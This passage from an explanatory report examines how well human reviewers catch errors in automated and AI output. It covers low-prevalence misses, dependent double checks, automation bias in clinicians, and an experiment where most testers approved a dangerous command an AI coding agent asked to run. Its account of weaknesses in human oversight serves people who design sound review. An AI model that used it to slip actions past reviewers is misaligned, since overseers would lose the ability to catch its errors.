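| Same discrimination, higher threshold | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Worse discrimination, threshold still midway | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

The catch rate falls in both of the lower rows, so the false alarm rate is needed to tell the two causes apart. A higher threshold lowers the false alarm rate, while worse discrimination raises it.

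A high threshold can be sensible. Suppose that 1% of items contain an error, the reviewer has a d′ of 2, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. To make the fewest mistakes, the reviewer should set a threshold so high that they catch only about 10% of the errors. They would then make between nine and ten mistakes in 1,000 items, compared with ten if they approved everything unread and about 159, nearly all of them false alarms, if they used the midway threshold. The midway threshold is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation may well think that it is, but a reviewer who hears complaints about every needless delay and rarely hears about a miss has little reason to act on that view.

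The experiments mostly suggest that people miss rare targets because they raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.80 standard deviations, measured against the spread between participants (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets changed by only 0.13, and the interval included zero. The direction of the threshold shift is hard to doubt, but its size is probably exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

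The shift may not be as large at a checkpoint. The participants were searching pictures, which is a different task from reading a paragraph or a table. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few reviewers get that feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reversed, and people put more borderline cases in the rare category. But a programmer who approves 200 commands and sees nothing break gets something close to feedback after every trial.

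*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. Its 60 participants searched for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target prevalence often added little to their predictions.

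The study's title is stronger than its conclusion that rarity probably acts both directly and through mind wandering. Several of the statistical models fitted the data almost equally well, and the researchers asked people about mind wandering but could not control it experimentally. But people whose minds had wandered also raised more false alarms, which worse discrimination can explain and a higher threshold cannot. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since reviewers may both object less readily and let their minds wander more often when errors are rare.

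A high threshold and poor discrimination need different remedies. A reviewer with a high threshold needs a reason to lower it, such as more frequent errors or heavier penalties for misses, but will then raise more false alarms too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's team tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the catch rate, and they also raised false alarms, as the theory predicts. A reviewer with poor discrimination needs better evidence, more skill or a rest, which can raise the catch rate without adding false alarms.

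### How sensible people come to perform empty checks

Participants in a laboratory study only have to check, while staff on a working ward have other work to do. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how primed checks became a formality on three English children's wards, which a pharmacist observed for 230 hours.

The rooms meant for preparing medicines were too small. In one hospital, a computer on a trolley took up the space of a second person, so two nurses working together didn't have enough room. Nurses mostly prepared medicines at the nurses' station instead, among alarms, doorbells and parents with questions. One hospital had bought red aprons to mark nurses who shouldn't be interrupted, but staff usually used the boxes of aprons to prop up a laptop.

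The rules also seemed arbitrary to the nurses who had to follow them. A nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler alone, but giving it with a yellow spacer (a plastic tube that helps a child inhale the drug) required two people. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

This nurse was making the same calculation as in the signal detection example. A familiar dose is very unlikely to be wrong, and a full check takes minutes that other patients need. The reasoning fails only when something has changed unnoticed, such as the strength of the syrup in the bottle, which is what the check is meant to catch. Managers had their own reasons to keep the rule. When a medication safety officer asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the second check for oral medicines, it immediately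 said no.

Other studies have found similar reasons. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey of 48 nurses in a British children's hospital, in which 85% named interruptions as a barrier to double-checking, 83% named staff shortages and workload, and 65% said a second nurse wasn't available. Nurses also checked less when they knew the patient or drug well, or when they trusted their colleague.

The review found only four attempts to improve matters:

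| Setting | What the hospital did | Double checks before | Double checks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, US rehabilitation units | Training, posters and a sticker for the second nurse to sign | 35% | 72% |
| Infusion pumps, US children's hospital | Reminders, weekly results and a check built into the pause before each procedure | 0% | 90% |
| High-risk drugs, Chinese hospital | A standard protocol, barcodes and inspections | not given | 100% |
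| Dose calculations, Malaysian neonatal unit | Lectures, posters, feedback and a written procedure | 79.3% | 4.7% |

Double-checking almost vanished at the Malaysian hospital, although its programme seems as reasonable as the others. The researchers blamed a shortage of second nurses and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues, and lectures can't fix either problem. Their figures came from covert observation, whereas the insulin figures are counts of signed stickers and the Chinese figures come from inspections and records. Some of the apparent success elsewhere may therefore reflect better paperwork rather than more double-checking.

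The infusion-pump programme is the most convincing of the four. Staff did the check during a pause that the team already took before each procedure, so nobody had to look for a colleague, and more than 90% of cases started without delay. It is also the only programme for which the review reports any errors caught. Staff corrected four programming mistakes before they reached a patient, but nobody knows how many mistakes the second person missed.

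### The more reliable the system, the worse its supervisor

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its human operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseers lose both alertness and skill, but the evidence is much stronger for the loss of alertness.

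Experiments have measured the loss of alertness directly. In Skitka's experiment, students with an aid overlooked events that students without one almost never missed. Wolfe's participants were four times as likely to miss a target when targets were rare. Both effects appeared within a single session.

A more reliable system still gives better results, but the reviewers' higher miss rate offsets part of the gain. By the residual error formula, Wolfe's participants missed a target in 3.5% of all images when half contained one, and in 0.3% when 1% did. Missed targets became about 12 times rarer, while targets themselves became 50 times rarer. Suppose a team measured a 7% miss rate on an error-prone early version of a pipeline and assumed it would hold for an improved version with errors in 1% of outputs. The team would expect 0.07% of outputs to contain errors after review. If its reviewers'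 miss rate rose as it did for Wolfe's participants, the actual figure would be 0.3%, about four times as high.

The evidence on skill is more mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on professionals who lose skills as they rely on AI, along with early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very indirect evidence about the ability to spot a wrong odds ratio. They also cite experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. This shows that the developers take shortcuts, but not that they used to be more careful. To test properly whether relying on AI erodes skill, researchers would need to plant errors in the work that the same reviewers check over many months, and compare how many they catch with how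 many are caught by colleagues who still do the task by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. Agents do give the user more work to check, but whether people can learn to cope with it remains an open question.

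The most speculative part of the argument concerns training. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make the next round of review even more superficial. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but offer no measurements of it. They recommend that developers who train on approvals audit them against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. These audits would also help show whether the loop exists.

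## How much protection is lost when checks are not independent?

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of errors (20% of 20%). In the five-step evidence review described earlier, 185 of every 1,000 runs contained an error. One such reviewer would let 37 of those runs through, and two would let through about seven.

This sum works only if the second reviewer is as good at catching the errors that the first one missed as at catching any others. The general rule is:

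P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term is a conditional probability. If it equals the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate, the two checks are statistically independent. If it is higher, they are dependent, and the second reviewer adds less protection than the 4% suggests. An independent check in the hospital sense is meant to bring the checks closer to statistical independence but doesn't guarantee it.

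### The nuclear industry's formulas

Engineers who assess nuclear power plant safety have long needed a number for that last term. Many still take it from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann, which describes a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). The handbook sorts dependence into five levels, each with its own formula. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates these formulas. In the table, N is the probability that the second check fails when used alone. The last three columns show the results for the 185 faulty runs, with N set at 20% for both reviewers.

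| Dependence | Second check fails, given that the first failed | With N = 20% | Both miss | Faulty runs let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 20% | 4% | 7 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8% | 9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 6.3% | 12 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12% | 22 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% | 37 |

Yang and Park note that all five are versions of one formula, a + (1 − a)N, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The formula can be read as the second check repeating the first one's failure in a share a of cases and working independently in the rest. At high dependence (a = 1/2), a reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors catches only 40% of the errors the first reviewer missed.

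Low dependence does little harm in this example, but it matters far more when the reviewers are good. If each misses only 1% of errors, two independent reviewers would together miss 1 error in 10,000, two with low dependence would miss about 6, and two with high dependence would miss about 50. Very low error rates calculated by multiplying several small miss rates therefore deserve the most suspicion.

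Analysts choose the level of dependence largely by judgement, considering how closely two tasks are related in function, how near they are in space, and how soon one follows the other. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, say there are no "cut-and-dried rules". They advise analysts to decide first whether the tasks are fully independent or fully dependent. If neither fits, they advise choosing low or high dependence according to which extreme is closer, or moderate if the analyst can't tell.

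Bell and Swain work through an example in a control room after a small leak of reactor coolant. One operator works the control panels while another directs a junior colleague by telephone. They judged that the operator on the telephone would mostly rely on the one at the panels but would still catch about half of that person's errors, so they chose high dependence. The operator at the panels had a 2% chance of skipping a given step under stress. The chance that the step stayed skipped was 1.02% with high dependence, compared with 0.04% if the two operators had been independent. Their judgement about dependence therefore raised the estimate about 25-fold.

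According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented technical basis for the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 in its formulas, and recommended revising them as data came in. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a model based on how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions, but Yang and Park report that the field still relies on the old formulas.

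They have begun to test the values with data from student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates of a ranged from about 20% to 100%, which would put all eight above the handbook's moderate level. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures. Every pair listed had at least one double failure, and the first action never failed more than about five times, so no estimate could have been much below 20%. The same student also performed both actions, so the data are of little use for judging how well one person checks another.

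Westbrook's simulation with planted medication errors allows a rough comparison between checks by one person and checks by two. Single checks missed 33.7% of the errors, so two statistically independent checks should have missed about 11%. Pairs required to check independently missed 22.3%, close to the 22.5% predicted by the handbook's formula for high dependence. The match is partly luck, and dependence may not explain the whole shortfall, since nurses seem to have checked less well when a colleague was also going to check. But even if each nurse in a pair caught 10% fewer errors than a nurse working alone, independence would predict a joint miss rate of about 16%, still below the observed 22.3%.

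### Errors that are hard for everyone

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never communicate. Suppose a pipeline produces 100 errors, 50 easy to catch and 50 hard. Each reviewer misses 5% of the easy errors, such as a patient count with an extra zero, and 75% of the hard ones, such as an inverted odds ratio.

The first reviewer misses 40 of the 100 errors, on average 2.5 easy ones and 37.5 hard ones. The second reviewer works in another building and doesn't know what the first one decided, but nearly all of the 40 remaining errors are hard, so the second reviewer misses 28 of them. Multiplying the two overall miss rates of 40% would give 16 missed errors.

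The gap has an exact size. If two reviewers are equally good and decide separately about each error, then:

P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors

The square of the average miss rate is 0.16 and the variance is 0.35², or 0.1225, so both reviewers miss about 28% of the errors. The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard to spot. At a 40% miss rate, the handbook's formula for high dependence also gives 28%, so two strangers can do no better than two colleagues who rely on each other's checks.

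Adding more people helps less and less. Five reviewers would still miss 12% of the errors, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. They would also agree with one another about most of what they found, which could persuade a team that little was left to find. (Methods that estimate the number of remaining errors from the overlap between reviewers are open to the same bias.)

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

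The best-known test of whether people working separately make independent mistakes comes from software. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams each write a version of the same program, then choosing the output by vote. This method, N-version programming, depends on the versions rarely failing together. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

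Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each, before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

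The programs were very reliable on their own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the million tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight failed at once on two of them.

The counts for individual programs show how differently two partners can perform as a check. One Virginia program failed 323 tests. A program from California failed 936 tests, and those included all 323. By chance, the two should have shared less than one failure. Another California program was the worst of the 27, with 9,656 failures, but it shared only 36 with the Virginia program. It would therefore have been much the better check, because it was right on 89% of the tests that the Virginia program got wrong, while the more reliable program was right on none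 of them. (Two programs that fail the same test may still give different wrong answers, so comparing them could reveal some of these failures.)

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot a possible arrangement of the points when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined turned up at both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the shared mistakes.

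Knight and Leveson offered two main explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Alternatively, people may also make many individual mistakes, but compilers and tests remove most of those and leave the shared ones. The second explanation is a concern for pipelines that put a human checkpoint after automatic tests. The tests remove the easy errors, as the first reviewer did in the example above, so the person may catch a much smaller share of the remaining errors than they would in unfiltered work.

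Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment used one problem, short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines and mostly inexperienced programmers, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it never works. The argument about reviewers depends only on this weaker claim, which is hard to dispute.

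This question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions of a program from one specification. The gain will depend on whether the models fail on the same inputs. Shared failures also limit what an AI reviewer can add.

### What a reviewer inherits from the model

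A checkpoint in a pipeline has another source of dependence, because the model that did the work often supplies the evidence used to judge it. If the model misreads an odds ratio in a trial report, its number, summary and explanation will all agree because they come from the same misreading. A reviewer who reads only these has no independent evidence for checking the number.

The formula a + (1 − a)N also applies here, with a as the share of errors that leave no trace in what the reviewer sees. If half of the errors leave no trace in the model's summary, a reviewer who misses 20% of errors when reading the original trial reports will miss 60% when reading only the summary. Adding a second, equally careful reader of the summary lowers this to 52%, which is still far more than the 20% missed by one reviewer with the trial reports.

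Links to sources help reviewers catch only some errors, and only if they open the links. If the model chose the sources, it may have left out a study that contradicts its conclusion. Reading the model's reasoning first also makes the review a primed check, like most of the checks on the Sydney wards.

Teams can separate a check from the original work in at least five ways, and each removes a different cause of shared misses.

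| What differs | In the evidence review | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone else checks the extraction table | One person's slips, habits and attachment to their own answer | Errors that are hard for everyone |
| Evidence | The reviewer works from the trial reports instead of the model's summary | Errors that the model carried into its own account | Errors in the trial reports, and studies that the search missed |
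| Method | The reviewer recalculates the odds ratio from the patient counts | Blind spots of one way of working | A wrong question or wrong instructions |
| Time | The reviewer returns to the table the next day | Tiredness, and memory of the earlier calculation | Lasting misunderstandings |
| Incentive | The reviewer doesn't answer for the deadline | Reasons to let a doubtful result pass | Errors that the reviewer honestly fails to see |

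Changing the second reviewer's method can help more than changing the person, because a new method can change which errors are hard. Teams usually think of a different person first, but Knight and Leveson's students were different people in different US states, and they still made the same mistakes. Suppose that, for the 100 errors above, the second reviewer's method reverses the difficulty, so that this reviewer misses 75% of the easy errors and only 5% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but less than 4% of the errors get past both, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. Real methods are rarely such perfect opposites, but someone who recalculates an odds ratio from the patient counts may catch an inverted ratio that reads well and miss a clumsy sentence that a careful reader would catch.

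For most pipelines, giving the reviewer different evidence is probably the best place to start, because a new reviewer, or the same one on another day, can't recover information that the model's summary left out. It also takes more work, because someone has to open the trial reports. A team without time to do this for every number could do it for the few that would change the conclusion if they were wrong, provided that a person, not the model, chooses them.

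## Do professionals catch errors in a single AI-written draft or recommendation?

In the simplest checkpoint, one qualified person reviews one piece of AI output, such as a draft message, a suggested diagnosis or a table of extracted numbers. Most experiments on this kind of review come from medicine. In some, researchers planted errors and observed how reviewers handled them. In others, they counted only the errors left in the finished work, which makes the reviewer's contribution harder to judge.

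### Draft messages and clinical notes

Some primary care doctors now use drafts written by a language model to answer patients' online messages. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewed drafts that contained planted errors, and the trade magazine Medical Economics reported that most of the doctors missed critical mistakes.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot programmes used few of the AI-written drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used before sending them. But a clinic can't estimate what share of errors its doctors catch by counting edited drafts, because a doctor can shorten a message and make its tone warmer while leaving a wrong instruction in place.

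Doctors' own reports have a similar problem, because nobody can report an error they didn't notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all of it, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. The doctors who correct little may have better software or may read less carefully, and the survey can't show which.

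Human checking worked much better for notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of such tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those figures are shares of notes, checking removed the significant errors from about 88% of the notes that had them. A clinician who checks a note soon after the consultation remembers what the patient said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. According to the same paper, omissions are harder to spot because the clinician has to notice that something is missing.

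### Wrong diagnostic advice

A doctor has less to check a suggested diagnosis against. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

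Physicians who received unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some faulty advice. After adjustment, the second group also scored 14 percentage points lower on overall diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Both averages include the three cases in which nobody tampered with the advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. The physicians who read the faulty advice may have done even worse, because NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, and the others couldn't be misled by advice they never saw.

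The Pakistani trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't isolate how much harm the wrong advice did. Good advice may have raised the first group's scores, which would explain part of the gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

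It also doesn't show whether the training helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Twenty hours of training didn't make these physicians immune, but untrained physicians might have done worse.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Anyone who reads a suggested diagnosis before forming their own opinion is primed by it, whether it came from an AI system or a person.

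Showing the model's reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than their first, or worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't correct this. The estimates are extremely imprecise (one odds ratio has an interval from about 6 to nearly 5,900), but the result is plausible because a model's explanation usually contains the same mistakes as its answer.

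### What experience buys

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience makes people less likely to follow wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

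| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got fewer than half of those mammograms right. When the suggestion was right, the three experience groups were nearly equally accurate. A team that judges its reviewers on everyday work, most of which the model gets right, may therefore not know which of them would catch an error.

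The drop is probably a poor estimate of what happens in a clinic. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with unaided reading, and a radiologist could reject a suggestion and still pick another wrong category. No patient's care depended on the answer. Wrong suggestions were far more common than they would be in clinical use, and the effect of rarity on attention suggests radiologists might check less carefully if errors were rarer.

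A more recent simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. Experience was protective here too, with an odds ratio of 0.09 for more advanced training, but an effect that large from 20 people needs confirmation.

Reviewers have even less to react to when the AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The group was small and the test set contained unusually many AI errors. Still, the result closely resembles that of Skitka's flight simulator study, where people with an automated aid overlooked events that the aid didn't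 flag.

### Two ways to check extracted data

Evidence reviewers were arguing about how to check extracted data long before language models were available. In double extraction, which is an independent check, two people read each trial report separately, then compare their tables and settle any differences. In verification, which is a primed check and takes less work, one person fills in the table and a second compares it with the report. A person who checks a table filled in by a model is also doing a primed check.

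Buscemi and colleagues (2006) used 30 trials to compare verification with double extraction. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, give the error rates from that comparison as 17.7% with verification and 14.5% with double extraction. They also cite a 2019 trial by Li and colleagues that found rates of 16% with verification and 15% with double extraction.

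The gain from independence was therefore only one to three errors per 100 items. Double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average in Buscemi's study, according to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017). The choice of method made little difference to the pooled results of the six meta-analyses involved.

This is a smaller advantage than the hospital evidence might suggest, probably because the person verifying a table sees the first person's answers but can also check them against the trial report. The comparison is weakened by its answer key, which Buscemi's team based on one person's extraction that a statistician had verified. If verification tends to miss certain errors, the key may have contained some of them.

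Mathes and colleagues' article contains an error that appeared after a check. One of them extracted the data and a second verified it, and the notes to their table correctly label Buscemi's main result, 21.7%, as a relative difference. But in the text they call it a risk difference, which a reader would take to mean about 22 extra errors per 100 items. The true figure was about three.

Zhu and colleagues compared double extraction with extraction by one person working alone. Postgraduate medical students in China extracted the number of patients and the number of events in each of two groups from each of 20 trials. Then 43 pairs compared their tables and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. The students working alone got 35.2% of the numbers wrong, compared with 22.4% for the pairs.

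If two people's errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 12% of the numbers, so a pair that settled every disagreement correctly would have had an error rate of at most 12%. The actual rate was very close to 24%, which is what the nuclear handbook's formula for high dependence gives. Some pairs must have made the same mistake, or discussed a disagreement and chosen the wrong answer.

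The comparison reduced the share of trials with a wrong number from 52% to 30%. It did not reduce the share in which a student had matched numbers to the wrong group, which went from 10% to 13%, an increase that could be due to chance. Each trial seems to have been counted under only one type of error, so some trials may have been counted as mix-ups only after their wrong numbers were corrected. Zhu and colleagues suspect the students focused on whether each number was right and ignored which group it belonged to.

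A mix-up like this can be worse than a wrong number. A complete swap of the two groups inverts the odds ratio, yet every number in the table still matches one in the report.

### When a language model extracts first

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction with and without AI in six systematic reviews that were already under way. Three versions of Claude extracted data from 63 studies, and a person verified the results. Other reviewers extracted the same data without AI. Adjudicators then judged 9,341 items without knowing which method had produced them.

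| Study | Methods compared | Items wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buscemi and colleagues | Verification by a second person, or double extraction | 17.7%, or 14.5% | Double extraction took 49 minutes longer |
| Zhu and colleagues | One student alone, or a pair after comparing tables | 35.2%, or 22.4% | Comparing took about 27 minutes |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | People only, or Claude with human verification | 11.0%, or 9.0% | Claude with verification was 41 minutes shorter per study |

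The rows use different trials and different definitions of an error, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Gartlehner and colleagues found that AI with human verification was slightly more accurate than people alone and much faster. Major error rates were about the same, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without. The adjudicators had to use judgement to classify errors, and the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently, but neither problem seems likely to hide a large disadvantage for the AI-assisted method.

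This is good evidence for the method as a whole but weak evidence about the human check, because the error rates describe the finished tables. Claude may have made many errors that the reviewers caught, or it may have made few and the reviewers may have added little. To find out, researchers would have to score the model's tables before and after human verification.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much there can be to correct in an AI-written draft. A language model drafted records of research papers, and the researchers verified them against the papers. They changed at least one of 13 fields in 31 of the first 68 records. They didn't log individual changes, so they could have changed anywhere from 3.5% to 46% of the values in those 68 records.

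A second pass turned up 19 wrong values, all in the same field. The pipeline had entered "mixed" as the source of the data when the papers described it as either human or AI-generated. "Mixed" is plausible on any one record, and looks suspicious only when someone lists that field for all the records and sees the same answer repeated. A person who checks one record at a time doesn't see that repetition.

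Both models and people omit information. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that the values language models extracted were mostly right, but that the models consistently left out key information. Missed items were also the most common error in Gartlehner's study, with or without AI. In the AI-assisted tables, 99.2% of the recorded values were correct.

*GUEST* (2026), a set of preliminary guidelines for using AI in literature reviews, recommends a popular safeguard, which is to have the model supply a quotation or page reference for every value it extracts. A reviewer can then check each value quickly. But a reviewer who checks only these references won't find values the model missed, because those have no reference.

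A page reference can also lend support to a wrong value. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) had a language model check tables that people had filled in. The researchers swapped two columns and some rows, which put 40 cells in the wrong place. The model detected none of these errors and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries. Like Zhu's students, it failed to check whether correct information was in the right place.

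In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took 26.6 seconds per study to fill in the table. With human review, the total was just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than extraction by a person. Review takes up nearly all of that time, so a team under pressure to save more can do so only by reviewing less.

These results may not carry over to every review or to current models. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports accuracy of only 37.0% to 66.7% for AI on some regulatory and clinical-trial tasks. But the Claude versions that Gartlehner and colleagues used are now well out of date. Better models will leave fewer errors, though the people who verify their tables may miss a larger share of those that remain. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated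 Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a planned comparison of AI-assisted and human-only extraction.

### Why review works for some outputs

Having the source at hand matters, but it isn't enough. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions, and the physicians in Pakistan could look things up. Neither group had a quick way to compare the AI's output with the source. A reviewer can check that a trial enrolled 212 patients with one look at the right page, but a radiologist has to read the mammogram again to check a BI-RADS category.

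Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can easily check its output. During a colonoscopy, for example, software can mark a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor looks at that spot. In a trial with 685 patients, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

The result was different in a trial of open-ended diagnosis, which gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians with access evidently failed to benefit from a good deal of correct advice, whereas the physicians in Pakistan accepted a good deal of wrong advice. Both results would follow if doctors struggle to tell the model's good advice from its bad advice. In signal detection theory, this is poor discrimination,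 and making doctors more suspicious wouldn't fix it. Sánchez presents the idea as an untested hypothesis, and the GPT-4 trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little.

Knowledge helps reviewers catch errors that contradict something they know. A very experienced radiologist has seen enough mammograms for a wrong category to look wrong. But a reviewer can't work out from general expertise how many patients dropped out of a particular trial. Mathes and colleagues describe a study in which people with minimal, moderate and substantial overall experience of data extraction and reviews had error rates of 24.3%, 26.4% and 25.4%. Zhu's students made fewer errors if they had some experience, so a little practice may help beginners even if further years add nothing.

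The effect of time is harder to assess, because none of these experiments varied how much time people had for the same task. The physicians in Pakistan were not rushed, with an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Clinicians in the simulations covered by *For the record* took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, and Zhu's pairs spent less than three minutes per trial comparing their tables. More time probably helps only if reviewers spend it reading the source. A team that saves 41 minutes per study by letting a model extract the data could use ten of those minutes to search each report for data missing from the table.

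## Do people catch errors when an AI agent asks for approval or hands over finished work?

Someone who supervises an AI agent has more to check than a doctor reviewing one draft message. They may approve dozens of small actions in an afternoon, accept or reject a plan, and then judge finished work that took the agent many steps. Experiments, mostly in programming, have measured how often people catch dangerous actions and faulty finished work. For plans, the best available figures show only how often users reject them.

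### One dangerous command in a coding session

The 13.6% catch rate quoted earlier for dangerous commands comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. A chart from Anthropic calls them developers, so most could presumably read the commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

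In all, 143 testers blocked the command. With a sample this large, chance could shift the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisably dangerous.

It is less clear what the testers thought was at stake. They weren't working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. Some may have understood the command and approved it anyway, and might be more careful with their own files. But they also knew about the evaluation, which should have made them more careful than usual.

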